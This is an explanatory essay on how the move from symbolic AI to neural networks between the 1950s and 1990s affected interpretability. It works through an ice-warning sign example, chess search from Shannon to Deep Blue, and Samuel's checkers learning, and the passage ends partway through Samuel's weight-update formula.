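# From symbolic AI to neural networks, 1950s to 1990s: how the change of method affected people's understanding of AI systems

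## The two methods and four meanings of understanding a system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that seem to require intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, diagnosing an illness or recognising a face. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, researchers mainly used two methods. Symbolic AI builds programs from explicit symbols, rules and search procedures that people write. Connectionism builds neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are set by a training procedure. Symbolic AI led the field for most of the period, but neural networks lead it today. Many writers describe this change as a loss of understanding, because programmers knew what the old programs would do and why, and nobody knows this about the new systems. Whether these writers are right depends partly on what "understanding"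 a system means and partly on how the period's programs actually behaved.

### One task done both ways

According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the founding idea of symbolic AI was that a set of rules can represent knowledge and a program can use logic to manipulate it. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, by contrast, defined connectionist systems as "large networks of extremely simple numerical processors, massively interconnected and running in parallel".

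Suppose a roadside sign should light up when there is a danger of ice. Two sensors feed it. One gives a 1 if the air is cold and a 0 if it is mild; the other gives a 1 if the road is wet and a 0 if it is dry. A symbolic programmer, who knows that ice needs both cold and water, writes one line:

IF cold AND wet THEN light the sign.

A connectionist would use a threshold unit, a device that goes back to a model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. As Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, a history of the rivalry between the two methods, describe it, the unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. For the sign:

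light the sign if (*w*₁ × cold) + (*w*₂ × wet) is greater than 0.5.

A procedure, not a person, sets the final values of *w*₁ and *w*₂. It starts from any values, say 0.6 and −0.2, and takes the unit through the four possible states of the road, with the right answer for each. If the sign lights when it should stay dark, the procedure subtracts 0.2 from the weight of every input that was on. If the sign stays dark when it should light, the procedure adds 0.2 to those weights. On the cold, dry road the first sum is 0.6, so the sign lights wrongly and *w*₁ drops to 0.4. On the cold, wet road the sum is then only 0.2, so the sign wrongly stays dark and both weights go up by 0.2. After five corrections in total, the weights are 0.4 and 0.2 and the sign is right for all four states.

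| Road | Hand-written rule | Sum in the trained unit | Trained unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild, dry | dark | 0 | dark |
| cold, dry | dark | 0.4 | dark |
| mild, wet | dark | 0.2 | dark |
| cold, wet | lit | 0.6 | lit |

The two signs now behave identically, but their content came from different sources. Cardon and colleagues describe this difference as a reversal, in which the rules that people used to put into the machine become its output. The weights are also partly accidental. If both had started at zero, the same procedure would have stopped at 0.4 and 0.4, and the sign would have lit in the same cases. So the 0.2 on "wet" has meaning only in combination with the other weight and the threshold.

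Large modern networks learn in broadly this way. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, their billions of weights start out random, and an automatic process adjusts each weight slightly according to whether it made the correct answer more or less probable, then repeats this billions of times.

### The period in dates

In 1951 Marvin Minsky, then a student, built a small neural network. In 1956 a workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI its name, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a reasoning program, the Logic Theorist. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a trainable network for recognising images, between 1957 and 1961. Minsky and Seymour Papert published their criticism of perceptrons in 1969. In the 1970s governments cut their funding for AI. Expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, were at their peak in the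 early 1980s, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense in the same form. Neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, and the market for expert systems crashed at the end of the decade. In 1988 Yann LeCun joined Bell Laboratories, where he worked on networks that read printed and written characters. In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

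### Determinism, predictability, interpretability, explanation

People who say that they understand a system may mean any of four things.

*Determinism* means that the same program in the same state with the same input always does the same thing. Both versions of the ice sign are deterministic, since a trained unit with fixed weights computes the same sum every time. *Predictability* is how well a person can say beforehand what a system will do, whether they can foresee single moves or only overall results. *Interpretability* is how well a person can tell from a system's inner parts why it does what it does. An *explanation* is an account of why the system gave a particular output, in terms a person can follow.

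Everyday things often have one of these four properties and lack the rest. A music player on shuffle is deterministic, because its software computes the order of the songs from a starting number, and the same number always gives the same order. But the listener cannot predict the next song, see how the software works or get a reason for the choice. A dog that hides whenever the vacuum cleaner comes out is predictable, though nobody can find the habit by examining its brain, and one day it may not hide. Anyone can see how a ball gets out of a glass lottery drum, but nobody can predict its number, no two draws start alike, and there is no good answer to why it was 17. A friend who cancels dinner without warning can give an explanation, but the explanation does not describe what happened in the friend's brain and may not even be the true reason.

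The lottery also shows the difference between predicting a single event and predicting the overall result of many. No one can predict tonight's number, but over thousands of draws each ball will come up about equally often. A thermostat's owner, by contrast, knows that the heating will start when the room falls below 19 degrees, but has little idea what the year's fuel bill will be, because that depends on the winter.

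*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides interpretability more finely. A system is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if someone can prove that its training procedure will settle on an answer. The trained ice sign is easily simulatable but not fully decomposable, given what we just learned about the 0.2. Lipton distinguishes these three properties from explanation after the fact, and points out that humans give many such explanations despite having none of the three properties.

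A person can also understand a mechanism completely at one level and be lost at another. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates this with a car's differential in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* Someone who asks how the differential works does not want to hear about quantum fields, even though the fields do, in a sense, account for everything the gears do. Likewise, a researcher may know every weight in a network, and exactly how training produced it, and still be baffled by what the network does.

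This is why the phrase "black box" is ambiguous. It can mean that nobody can look inside a system, or that nobody has finished understanding what is there. Henry (2026) separates these two complaints in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, an amateur researcher's blog post. Anyone who has a network's weights can inspect its internal state layer by layer. Henry notes that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

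Some explanations describe the computation that produced an answer, while others only match the answers. A set of readable rules that agrees with a network nearly all the time may still be "an approximation of the model's decision boundary", the line between cases that get different answers (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). People can also disagree about what form a good explanation should take. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* held that connectionist models do explain behaviour, but in the manner of the physical sciences.

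### The argument that the change cost understanding

The common argument has four premises.

1. People could understand and foresee symbolic programs, because people had written their rules.
2. People cannot understand or foresee trained networks in this way, because nobody wrote their weights.
3. The field moved from symbolic programs to trained networks.
4. The difference in understanding comes from the method, not from the size or skill of the systems.

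Therefore the change of method reduced people's understanding of AI systems. Writers often leave out the fourth premise. Without it, the other three would be compatible with the much less interesting claim that small old programs were easier to follow than large new ones.

*XXAI* (2024) states the first two premises most plainly. It describes symbolic AI as a "completely transparent white box" and a neural network as a black box in which no human can trace the chains of cause and effect. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) adds that human-readable symbols and rules dominated from about the 1950s to the 1980s, whereas deep networks store what they learn in weights.

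Today people usually make this argument by comparing AI to farming. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that a character in a video game speaks a line because a human programmed it to, while generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase borrowed from a colleague, Chris Olah. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the soil and the trellis, but the resulting structure is hard to foresee or explain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says in VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "you're sort of growing it". Ruby's *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (2026) contrasts such things with a car, whose engineer could explain every part, given enough time.

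Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim easiest to check against a real program. They write in their supplement that Deep Blue's engineers could have stated the exact meaning of every number inside it and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. They add that work on the insides of modern networks has reached less than a thousandth of that understanding, but admit that they did not calculate the figure.

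Sebastian Hans (2026), in *Understanding how software works*, reaches a similar conclusion from determinism. Hans, a software architect, can trace a fault down through layers of ordinary software because each layer transforms the code in the same way every time, but a language model's output is "nondeterministic *by design*". This is a different argument, because the nondeterminism comes from a program drawing the next word at random from the probabilities the network has computed, and does not depend on whether a human wrote the weights.

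A mathematical result supports the fourth premise. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) counts one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its outputs, such as what is the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision, take less computation to answer. Under standard assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, linear models and decision trees are both strictly more interpretable than neural networks. This support is limited because the proof compares forms of model without considering who or what set their parameters. The trained ice sign, for example, is a linear model, so it belongs to the more interpretable class even though nobody wrote its weights.

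### Who doubts it

Lipton argues that rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, because an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) also warns that rule-based models can grow beyond what their users can understand. Cyc, for example, held 24.5 million rules by 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum. Reading them all at ten seconds each, without stopping, would take almost eight years.

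A blog post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, gives another argument against the first premise. A diagram in which "rain" and "sprinkler" point to "wet sidewalk" looks clear, but the mathematics does not use the words. If random strings replaced them, the model would work as before, but a reader could no longer tell what it was about. The ice sign's rule would likewise run just as well as IF X17 AND Q4. On this view, the hard part of interpretability is establishing what an internal symbol stands for in the world, which a label does not do.

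*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network joined to explicit rules can mislabel what it sees. Because a driving system must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, its network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights, and the car still stops correctly every time. The mistake surfaces when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights. Marra and colleagues still regard such mixed systems as typically interpretable by design, provided that the reasoning stays bounded in complexity and the symbols mean what people intend.

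Salvaggio (2026), in *The System From Nowhere*, objects to describing AI as a force that emerges spontaneously, because this leaves out the people who designed the product. The objection gives some reason to question the word "nobody" in the second premise, though it does not show that anyone can read the weights. There is also doubt about how much a loss of understanding would matter. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, considers interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour.

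The third premise is true only to a degree, and its dates are uncertain. The linguist Bender (2026) points out that the founders' proposal for the Dartmouth workshop already listed neural networks among its topics, so the field did not begin as purely symbolic. It is also unclear when the field turned to neural networks. Cardon and colleagues, who counted citations in scientific papers, find connectionism clearly dominant again from the mid-1990s, whereas IEEE Spectrum reports that both methods were out of academic fashion in that decade. In his introduction to Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Patrick Winston still described neural networks overtaking symbolic methods as something that some researchers hoped for. Symbolic methods did not disappear either. Marra and colleagues note that today's leading models rely on solvers and proof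 checkers, which are symbolic programs.

The remaining factor is size. A reader who replied to the post about labels argued that if one method needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and the other needs 5,000, the first is obviously easier to interpret, but that a trillion parameters are hardly easier to interpret than a quadrillion. *Neurons spike back* describes how a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. A computer vision researcher recalled the dismay of colleagues who believed in knowing why each part of a system was there, and who now faced a "big black box" with 100 million parameters. One of them asked LeCun whether these models really differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he answered that they were exactly the same. If he was right, either the small networks of the 1980s were already black boxes or networks became black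 boxes as they grew. The fourth premise depends on the small networks already being black boxes.

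## Searching the game tree: how chess programs chose their moves

Chess programs are a good test of the claim that people could understand symbolic programs and predict their behavior because people had written the rules. People wrote nearly everything in these programs, and many of their games are on record. Most of the programs follow a plan that Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out before any computer had played chess.

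### Why a machine has to estimate

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) first explains why a machine cannot play perfectly in practice. Chess has no element of chance and hides nothing from either player, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. To find out which, a machine could list every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and then work backwards. But a typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. Shannon estimated that a machine checking a million lines a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures work out to about 10¹⁰⁶ years. A dictionary with the right move for every position would also be impractical, because it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

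So the machine has to stop after a few moves and estimate which side is ahead. Shannon's estimate is an *evaluation function*, a formula that gives any position a number, positive if White is ahead and negative if Black is. For each item in the table below, the function subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by that item's points. It then adds up the results.

| Item | Points |
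|---|---|
| king | 200 |
| queen | 9 |
| rook | 5 |
| bishop or knight | 3 |
| pawn | 1 |
| doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| legal move open to the player | 0.1 |

The formula subtracts points for three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on the same file), backward (left behind by their neighbours) and isolated (without neighbours). Suppose White has an extra knight but one fewer pawn than Black, two doubled pawns to Black's none, and 35 legal moves to Black's 25. The score is 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, a modest advantage for White.

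The king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon took the values of the other pieces from ordinary chess advice and described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as his own rough estimates. He noted that changing the numbers would change the machine's style. A heavier penalty for weak pawns, for example, would make its play more positional. Anyone who knows chess can read this formula, object to a coefficient and guess roughly how changing it would affect the machine's play.

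### Minimax and the ten parts of the program

The positions that can arise from the present one form a *game tree*, which branches at every move. Programmers count its depth in *ply*, where one ply is a move by one side. A program that looked only one ply ahead would choose the move that led to the highest score. At two ply, it would also have to allow for an opponent who wants the score as low as possible.

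In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best replies, the three moves score +1, −7 and −6. The table adds example scores for the rest of the tree.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +3 | +9 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

White should play A, because its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of either other move. Move B could lead to +9, but only if Black blunders. This is the *minimax* rule, which takes the lowest score in each row and then picks the highest of those. For a deeper tree, the program works back from the far end to the present position, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

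Shannon divided the program into nine subprograms and a master program. They work on a list of 64 numbers, one per square, plus one number for whose turn it is. Each square's number ranges from −6 for a black king to 6 for a white king, with 0 for an empty square. One subprogram makes a move by changing the list. Six others list the possible moves of the six kinds of piece. The bishop's subprogram, for example, steps along a diagonal and lists a move for each empty square until it reaches a piece or the edge of the board. If it reaches an enemy piece, it lists a capture. It then goes on to the next diagonal. The eighth subprogram collects these lists and removes any move that would leave the king in check. The ninth computes the evaluation function. The master program tries the moves and replies in turn and applies minimax.

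The first eight subprograms are enough to play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. Any skill the complete program has must therefore come from the formula and the search.

### Type A and type B

Shannon called a strategy *type A* if it examined every move to a fixed depth, and he expected it to play slowly and badly. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate even at a millionth of a second per position. The search would also stop at the fixed depth even in the middle of an exchange of pieces. If the last move it examined were White's queen taking Black's, the formula would put White nine points ahead, although Black was about to take White's queen in return.

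His *type B* strategy addresses each fault. First, it follows a line of play until the position is quiet, roughly when neither side is in check or about to lose a piece. Second, it skips moves that do not look worth exploring. A separate formula rates checks and captures high and most other moves low, and the rating a move needs in order to be explored rises as the search looks further ahead. Chess masters are selective too. Shannon cited an experiment in which Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position. One of them considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all.

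Shannon saw that the second remedy could reject strong moves. A move that puts a piece where the opponent can take it looks bad at first, but is often very strong, because taking the piece may leave the opponent worse off.

### Pruning that cannot change the move

Programmers soon found a way to skip most of the tree without this danger. The method is called *alpha-beta pruning*, and John McCarthy first formulated it at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, according to Heath and Allum's *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*. The table above is large enough to show how it works.

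The program examines all three replies to A and finds that White can count on +1. It then turns to B, where the first reply scores −7. Black can therefore hold B to −7 or less, so B cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, which is higher than +1, so the program goes on to the second. That reply scores −6, so C cannot beat A either, and the program skips the third. It has examined six positions instead of nine. The skipped scores were +3, +9 and +5, but White would play A whatever they were.

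In deeper trees the program keeps two limits, alpha and beta, one for the result each player can already guarantee elsewhere in the tree. Edwards and Hart (1963) explained in *The α-β Heuristic* that the program need not examine a position further once it turns out so well for either player that the other would have avoided it with an earlier move.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it took White's moves in the order B, C, A, it would have to examine all nine positions. If it always looked at the best move first, it would examine only five. Edwards and Hart gave a formula for this ideal case. With *b* moves in every position and an even depth of *n* ply, the program examines 2*b*^(*n*/2) − 1 final positions instead of *bⁿ*. For 8 moves and 10 ply, this comes to 65,535 instead of 1,073,741,824.

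Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, made the same point in terms of computer time. His checkers program could evaluate about 66,000 boards in five minutes, whereas a billion would have taken over 1,000 hours. No program can order its moves perfectly without already knowing the best ones, but Samuel found that the savings in real games were still a thousandfold or more. His program guessed a good order by first searching a short way ahead from each move, and a bad guess slowed the search but did not change the move it chose.

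According to Heath and Allum, mathematicians have proved that alpha-beta pruning always chooses the same move as full minimax, or one of equal value. This holds only if both search to the same depth with the same formula. If the formula is wrong about a position, or a disaster lies one ply beyond the search depth, the pruned search makes the same mistake as the full search.

Type B selection has no such guarantee. Suppose move A in the table gives up a knight, and a type B program rejects the move after a short search. The program will then play C, which is seven points worse. Samuel's checkers program had this trouble with sacrifices, which players call pitches. Its short search was two or three ply deep, and a player who gives up a piece often wins it back later than that. Samuel tried several remedies and discarded most of them because they took too much computing time.

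### From selected moves back to nearly all moves

The early machines were so slow that most programmers accepted the risk. One early program, at Los Alamos in 1956, was type A, but it played a simplified game on a 6-by-6 board. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1988; first published in 1958) describes it as close to Shannon's scheme, with an evaluation function that added material and mobility. According to UC Irvine's *A brief history of computer game programs* (1997), the program took 12 minutes to search 4 ply, and it beat weak players.

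Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which ran on an IBM 704 computer, played the full game. It used eight questions about a position to pick seven plausible moves, then seven replies to each, and so on to a depth of 4 ply. That makes 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 positions. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for a film of the program, *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704*, gives the same number, and eight minutes as the time. Heath and Allum rate the program's play as very elementary, while the UC Irvine notes call it a passable amateur.

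Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written the Logic Theorist, built a chess program with Cliff Shaw in 1958. Their purpose was partly psychological. The magazine Dr. Dobb's describes it as the first program meant to imitate how grandmasters play, and Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* explains that it used rules of thumb from chess strategy to explore fewer moves. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

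Ten years later the best program was Mac Hack, by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a good chess player. He gave it about fifty rules of thumb, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. In 1967 it became the first program to play against people in a tournament. It earned a rating of 1400, about the level of a good high-school player. The UC Irvine notes give its record over four amateur tournaments as 3 wins, 3 draws and 12 losses. Mac Hack discarded fewer moves than Bernstein's program. It kept 15 moves at each of the first two ply, 9 at each of the next two and 7 after that, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*.

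David Slate and Larry Atkin began the return to type A with Chess, their series of programs at Northwestern University. The versions up to Chess 3.6 were type B and very successful. *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin, 1988) lists victories for the series in the US computer championship every year from 1970 to 1973. But by 1973 the code had become almost impossible to maintain, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, and the two men started again. Chess 4.0 examined every move, won that year's championship, and led other programmers to do the same. Slate and Atkin had helped write the old selection rules but found it easier to replace them than to keep working with them, which casts some doubt on the view that people understand whatever rules they write.

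Later chess programs dropped only half of Shannon's type B strategy, the selection of moves worth examining. They searched all moves to a fixed depth and then followed captures and checks further until the position was quiet, much as Shannon had advised.

*Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) describes another program, Blitz, that made the same change. Blitz began by discarding unpromising moves, but the time saved was often not worth the risk, and Robert Hyatt, who wrote it, switched to examining every move when he got the use of a Cray supercomputer. The most direct comparison between the two approaches came at the 1980 world computer championship. Belle, a full-width program running on special hardware built at Bell Laboratories, tied for first place with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence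 yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. But it was a single playoff, and Belle's special hardware makes the result weaker evidence of how selective search would have done at equal speed.

The table shows how much faster the programs became. The speeds for Bernstein's program and Belle are derived from the counts in the museum's catalogue and in Heath and Allum. Deep Blue's speed comes from its designers, and the others come from the UC Irvine notes.

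| Program | Period | Moves examined | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program | 1957 | 7 per position | about 6 | elementary play |
| Mac Hack | 1967 | 15, falling to 7 | about 10 | rating of 1400 |
| Chess 4.x | 1973 to mid-1970s | all | 270 to 600 | US computer champion, 1973 and 1975 |
| Belle | about 1980 | all | about 170,000 | world computer champion, master rating |
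| Deep Thought | 1988 | all | 750,000 | first tournament win against a grandmaster |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | nearly all | 200 million | beat the world champion |

### Deep Blue

At a 1984 conference, a panel of chess programmers discussed when a computer would be the undisputed expert at chess. Marsland, a panelist, records answers ranging from "in five years" to his own: never, or not until people knew the limits of human skill.

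Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, approached the problem as an engineer. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), he recalls that one of his original goals for Deep Thought was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, and with ideal alpha-beta pruning each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore adds about four ply, enough to take Belle from 8 or 9 ply to 12 or 13.

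Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. The next year, a faster version lost both games of an exhibition match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM hired Hsu and his colleagues, and their next machine, Deep Blue, won the first game of a match against Kasparov in 1996 but lost the match. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

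The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processing nodes, each with 16 specially designed chess chips. Each of the 480 chips could generate moves, evaluate positions and run the last part of an alpha-beta search on its own. Together they examined an average of 200 million positions a second, about 1,200 times Belle's speed. The search followed forcing lines much further than others, so it was not purely type A.

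In its slides for the Hot Chips conference, the team called chip speed "secondary" to fitting everything on one chip. The designers wanted an evaluation term for every piece of advice in chess books and every known weakness of chess computers, and they left room to add more if new weaknesses appeared. The finished evaluation function recognised roughly 8,000 patterns on the board, each with its own value. The team set most of these values by hand, partly in response to practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also used automatic procedures to find values that needed another look, including some for king safety. Deep Thought had relied more on automatic tuning, which fitted many of its weights to a collection of master games.

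The human knowledge that Slate and Atkin had removed from the choice of moves came back in the scoring of positions, where it did less harm. A bad selection rule can exclude the best move entirely, but a slightly wrong score for a rook on an open file is one term in a sum, and a deeper search often corrects it. The drawback was that Deep Blue's formula, unlike Shannon's, was too long to fit in a table of seven rows. Its designers could say what each of the 8,000 values was for, but no one could add them up in their head for even one of the 200 million positions.

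### Checkers, where search reached the end

In checkers, a smaller game than chess, search eventually made estimation unnecessary. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began their program, Chinook, in 1989. It combined a deep alpha-beta search and a hand-tuned evaluation function with tables of endgames. To make such a table, a computer starts from positions where the game is over and works backwards, marking each position as won, lost or drawn. When the search reaches a position in the table, the program can look up the exact result instead of estimating it.

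In 1992 the checkers program Chinook lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Tinsley had to withdraw from a second match in 1994 because of illness, and Chinook took the title. The two matches therefore did not settle whether Chinook was the better player.

In 2007, Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. By then their tables covered every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion of them, so a search from the opening position could stop when it reached them. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the search needed to visit only about 10¹⁴, for a reason similar to the one behind alpha-beta pruning. To show that a player can always draw, the proof must consider every move by the opponent, but only one good reply to each.

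Shannon knew that a verdict of this kind must exist for chess, but he thought no machine could reach it. It is also an odd sort of knowledge, because anyone with the tables and the search can find out that one move draws and another loses, but a player who asks why can usually be shown only more moves and replies from the game tree.

### What brute force taught about thinking

Many researchers found the success of these programs disappointing. Shannon had worried that his strategies relied too much on "brute force". He compared the machine to a beginner who knows a few principles and has tremendous energy for calculation, but no experience of the game. Heath and Allum write that by the 1990s the AI community regarded the methods of computer chess as simplistic. They regretted that the success of type A had drawn attention away from type B, which was closer to how grandmasters think.

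Donald Michie, who trained as a geneticist, had called chess the fruit fly of machine intelligence, a simple case from which researchers could learn about the general one. McCarthy complained in 1997 that AI researchers had behaved like geneticists who spend their time breeding fruit flies to race. He also pointed out, in a remark quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, that chess programs depend on the limited branching of the move tree. A method that needs few choices at each step may therefore not work on problems with many.

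The physicist Roger Penrose used a blunder by Deep Thought to argue that such machines understand nothing. A solid wall of pawns protected White's king from a much stronger black army, and White could draw by moving the king back and forth behind the pawns. Deep Thought, playing White, captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game. A beginner might see why this was wrong. The program's method explains the mistake, because a rook is worth five points and the defeat lay too many moves ahead for the search to find.

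Marsland replied that the critics had drawn the wrong lesson. Almost every method of choosing moves that reputable AI experts proposed had failed, while simple ideas, hard work and constant public testing had succeeded. He thought this discredited those who had declared human thought superior to mechanical procedures in chess, and suggested that many activities people call intellectual come down to calculation. Heath and Allum add that techniques developed for chess proved useful in other searches, such as those for mathematical proofs. Shannon had foreseen part of this dispute when he wrote that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

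The critics also wanted something that nobody knew how to supply. Samuel consulted some of the best checkers players in the world and found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". The better the player, the more confused and intuitive the play looked to Samuel. Programmers who wanted to copy such players had little to write down, and the selection rules they did write sometimes discarded the best move.

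Both sides can be right, because they were arguing about different things. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play world-class chess without thinking as people do, but it did not explain how de Groot's master managed with 44 positions. As chess programs grew stronger, the reasons for their moves became less familiar to people. Bernstein's program considered a move if it answered one of eight questions that a chess player might ask. A full-width program considered every legal move and played the one with the highest score after a search that no person could repeat by hand. This change happened within symbolic AI, in programs whose rules people had written, before neural networks played any part in championship chess.

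## Samuel's checkers program: learning that could still be read

Arthur Samuel's checkers program is a hard case for the common argument that separates hand-written systems from learned ones, because it was partly each. Samuel wrote the search and chose which features of a position the program scored, much as chess programmers did, but the program set the weights of those features itself through play. If learned weights are enough to make a system hard to understand, this one should have been hard to understand in the 1950s.

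Samuel worked at IBM. In 1955 he completed the first version of his program that could learn, and he showed it on television on February 24, 1956. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, IBM president Thomas Watson predicted that demonstrating the program to shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points, and it did.

### Why Samuel did not use a neural network

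Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) distinguishes two ways to make a machine learn. The first, which he called the "Neural-Net Approach", trains a randomly connected switching net by reward and punishment. The second is to build the equivalent of "a highly organized network" that can learn only certain specific things.

Samuel expected the first method to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but the nets people could build then were tiny compared with animal nervous systems. Warren McCulloch had compared the digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm. Samuel wrote in a footnote that extending the comparison to random nets would be unfair to the worm, because its nervous system is quite highly organized. The second method had to be reprogrammed for each task, but it was much more efficient and he could use it immediately.

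Samuel chose the organized network for these practical reasons, not so that people could read what it had learned. He did want a familiar activity, so that many people could make sense of the program's behavior, and he preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning.

### Rote learning

The simpler of Samuel's two learning methods was to store positions that came up in play, each with the score that the search had given it. If the program searches three ply ahead and finds a stored position at the end of a line, it uses the stored score instead of evaluating the position afresh. That score came from a three-ply search, so the new result reflects six ply of search. The program stores this result too, and a later game may extend it to nine.

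Samuel had to give the program what he called a sense of direction. Two kings almost always beat one, so in such an ending every move led to a position stored as a win, and the program had no basis for choosing the move that made progress. He therefore reduced each score slightly for every ply between the scored position and the present one. The program then chose quick wins over slow ones and slow losses over quick ones. It also had to forget some of its stored positions. Each had an age, which rose by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever the program used the position. The program deleted positions that grew too old.

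By 1959 the memory tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played openings very well and recognized most winning and losing endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had not greatly improved. Samuel rated it a rather better-than-average novice. He estimated that a significantly better middle game would require at least 20 times as many positions, or more than a million.

Anyone can look up a position in this memory and find its score. But the reasons for the scores aren't stored, so a person who read all 53,000 entries would still have to work out what the good positions had in common.

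### Learning by generalization

Samuel's other method kept general lessons instead of positions. The program scored positions with a weighted sum like Shannon's. It used 16 terms from a list of 38 that Samuel had written and kept the other 22 in reserve. Twenty-seven of the 38 measured a single feature, such as how many squares a side could move to or how many of its kings stood on the eight central squares. The rest combined two features, so a term might count only when a side was ahead in one and behind in the other. The difference in pieces was a separate term that the program could not alter.

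Samuel knew the list was imperfect. He had tried and failed to define some concepts that experts seemed to use, and he had found a few of the terms more or less by accident. He entered one term twice, under different names, to test how much the time when a term was introduced affected what happened to it.

The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel meant this drastic step to free Alpha from a set of weights that no small change could improve, even though better sets existed.

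Alpha had no teacher to supply the right score for a position, and its only measure was the formula it was meant to improve. Samuel got around this by relying on the search, because the further ahead a program looks, the less the quality of its formula matters. At each move, Alpha compared the score it had saved for the position at its previous move with the score that the search now backed up for the current position. Samuel called the difference *delta*. Learning from the difference between successive estimates later became known as temporal-difference learning.

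Suppose the saved score was 10 and the search now gives 18. Delta is +8, so the earlier score was probably too low. Terms that had pushed that score up deserve more weight, and terms that had pulled it down deserve less. For each term the program keeps a correlation coefficient, *C*, which runs from −1 to 1 and records how often the term's contribution had the same sign as delta. The update is:

new *C* = old *C* − (old *C* − 1)/*N* if the signs agree,

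new *C* = old *C* − (old *C* + 1)/*N* if they differ.

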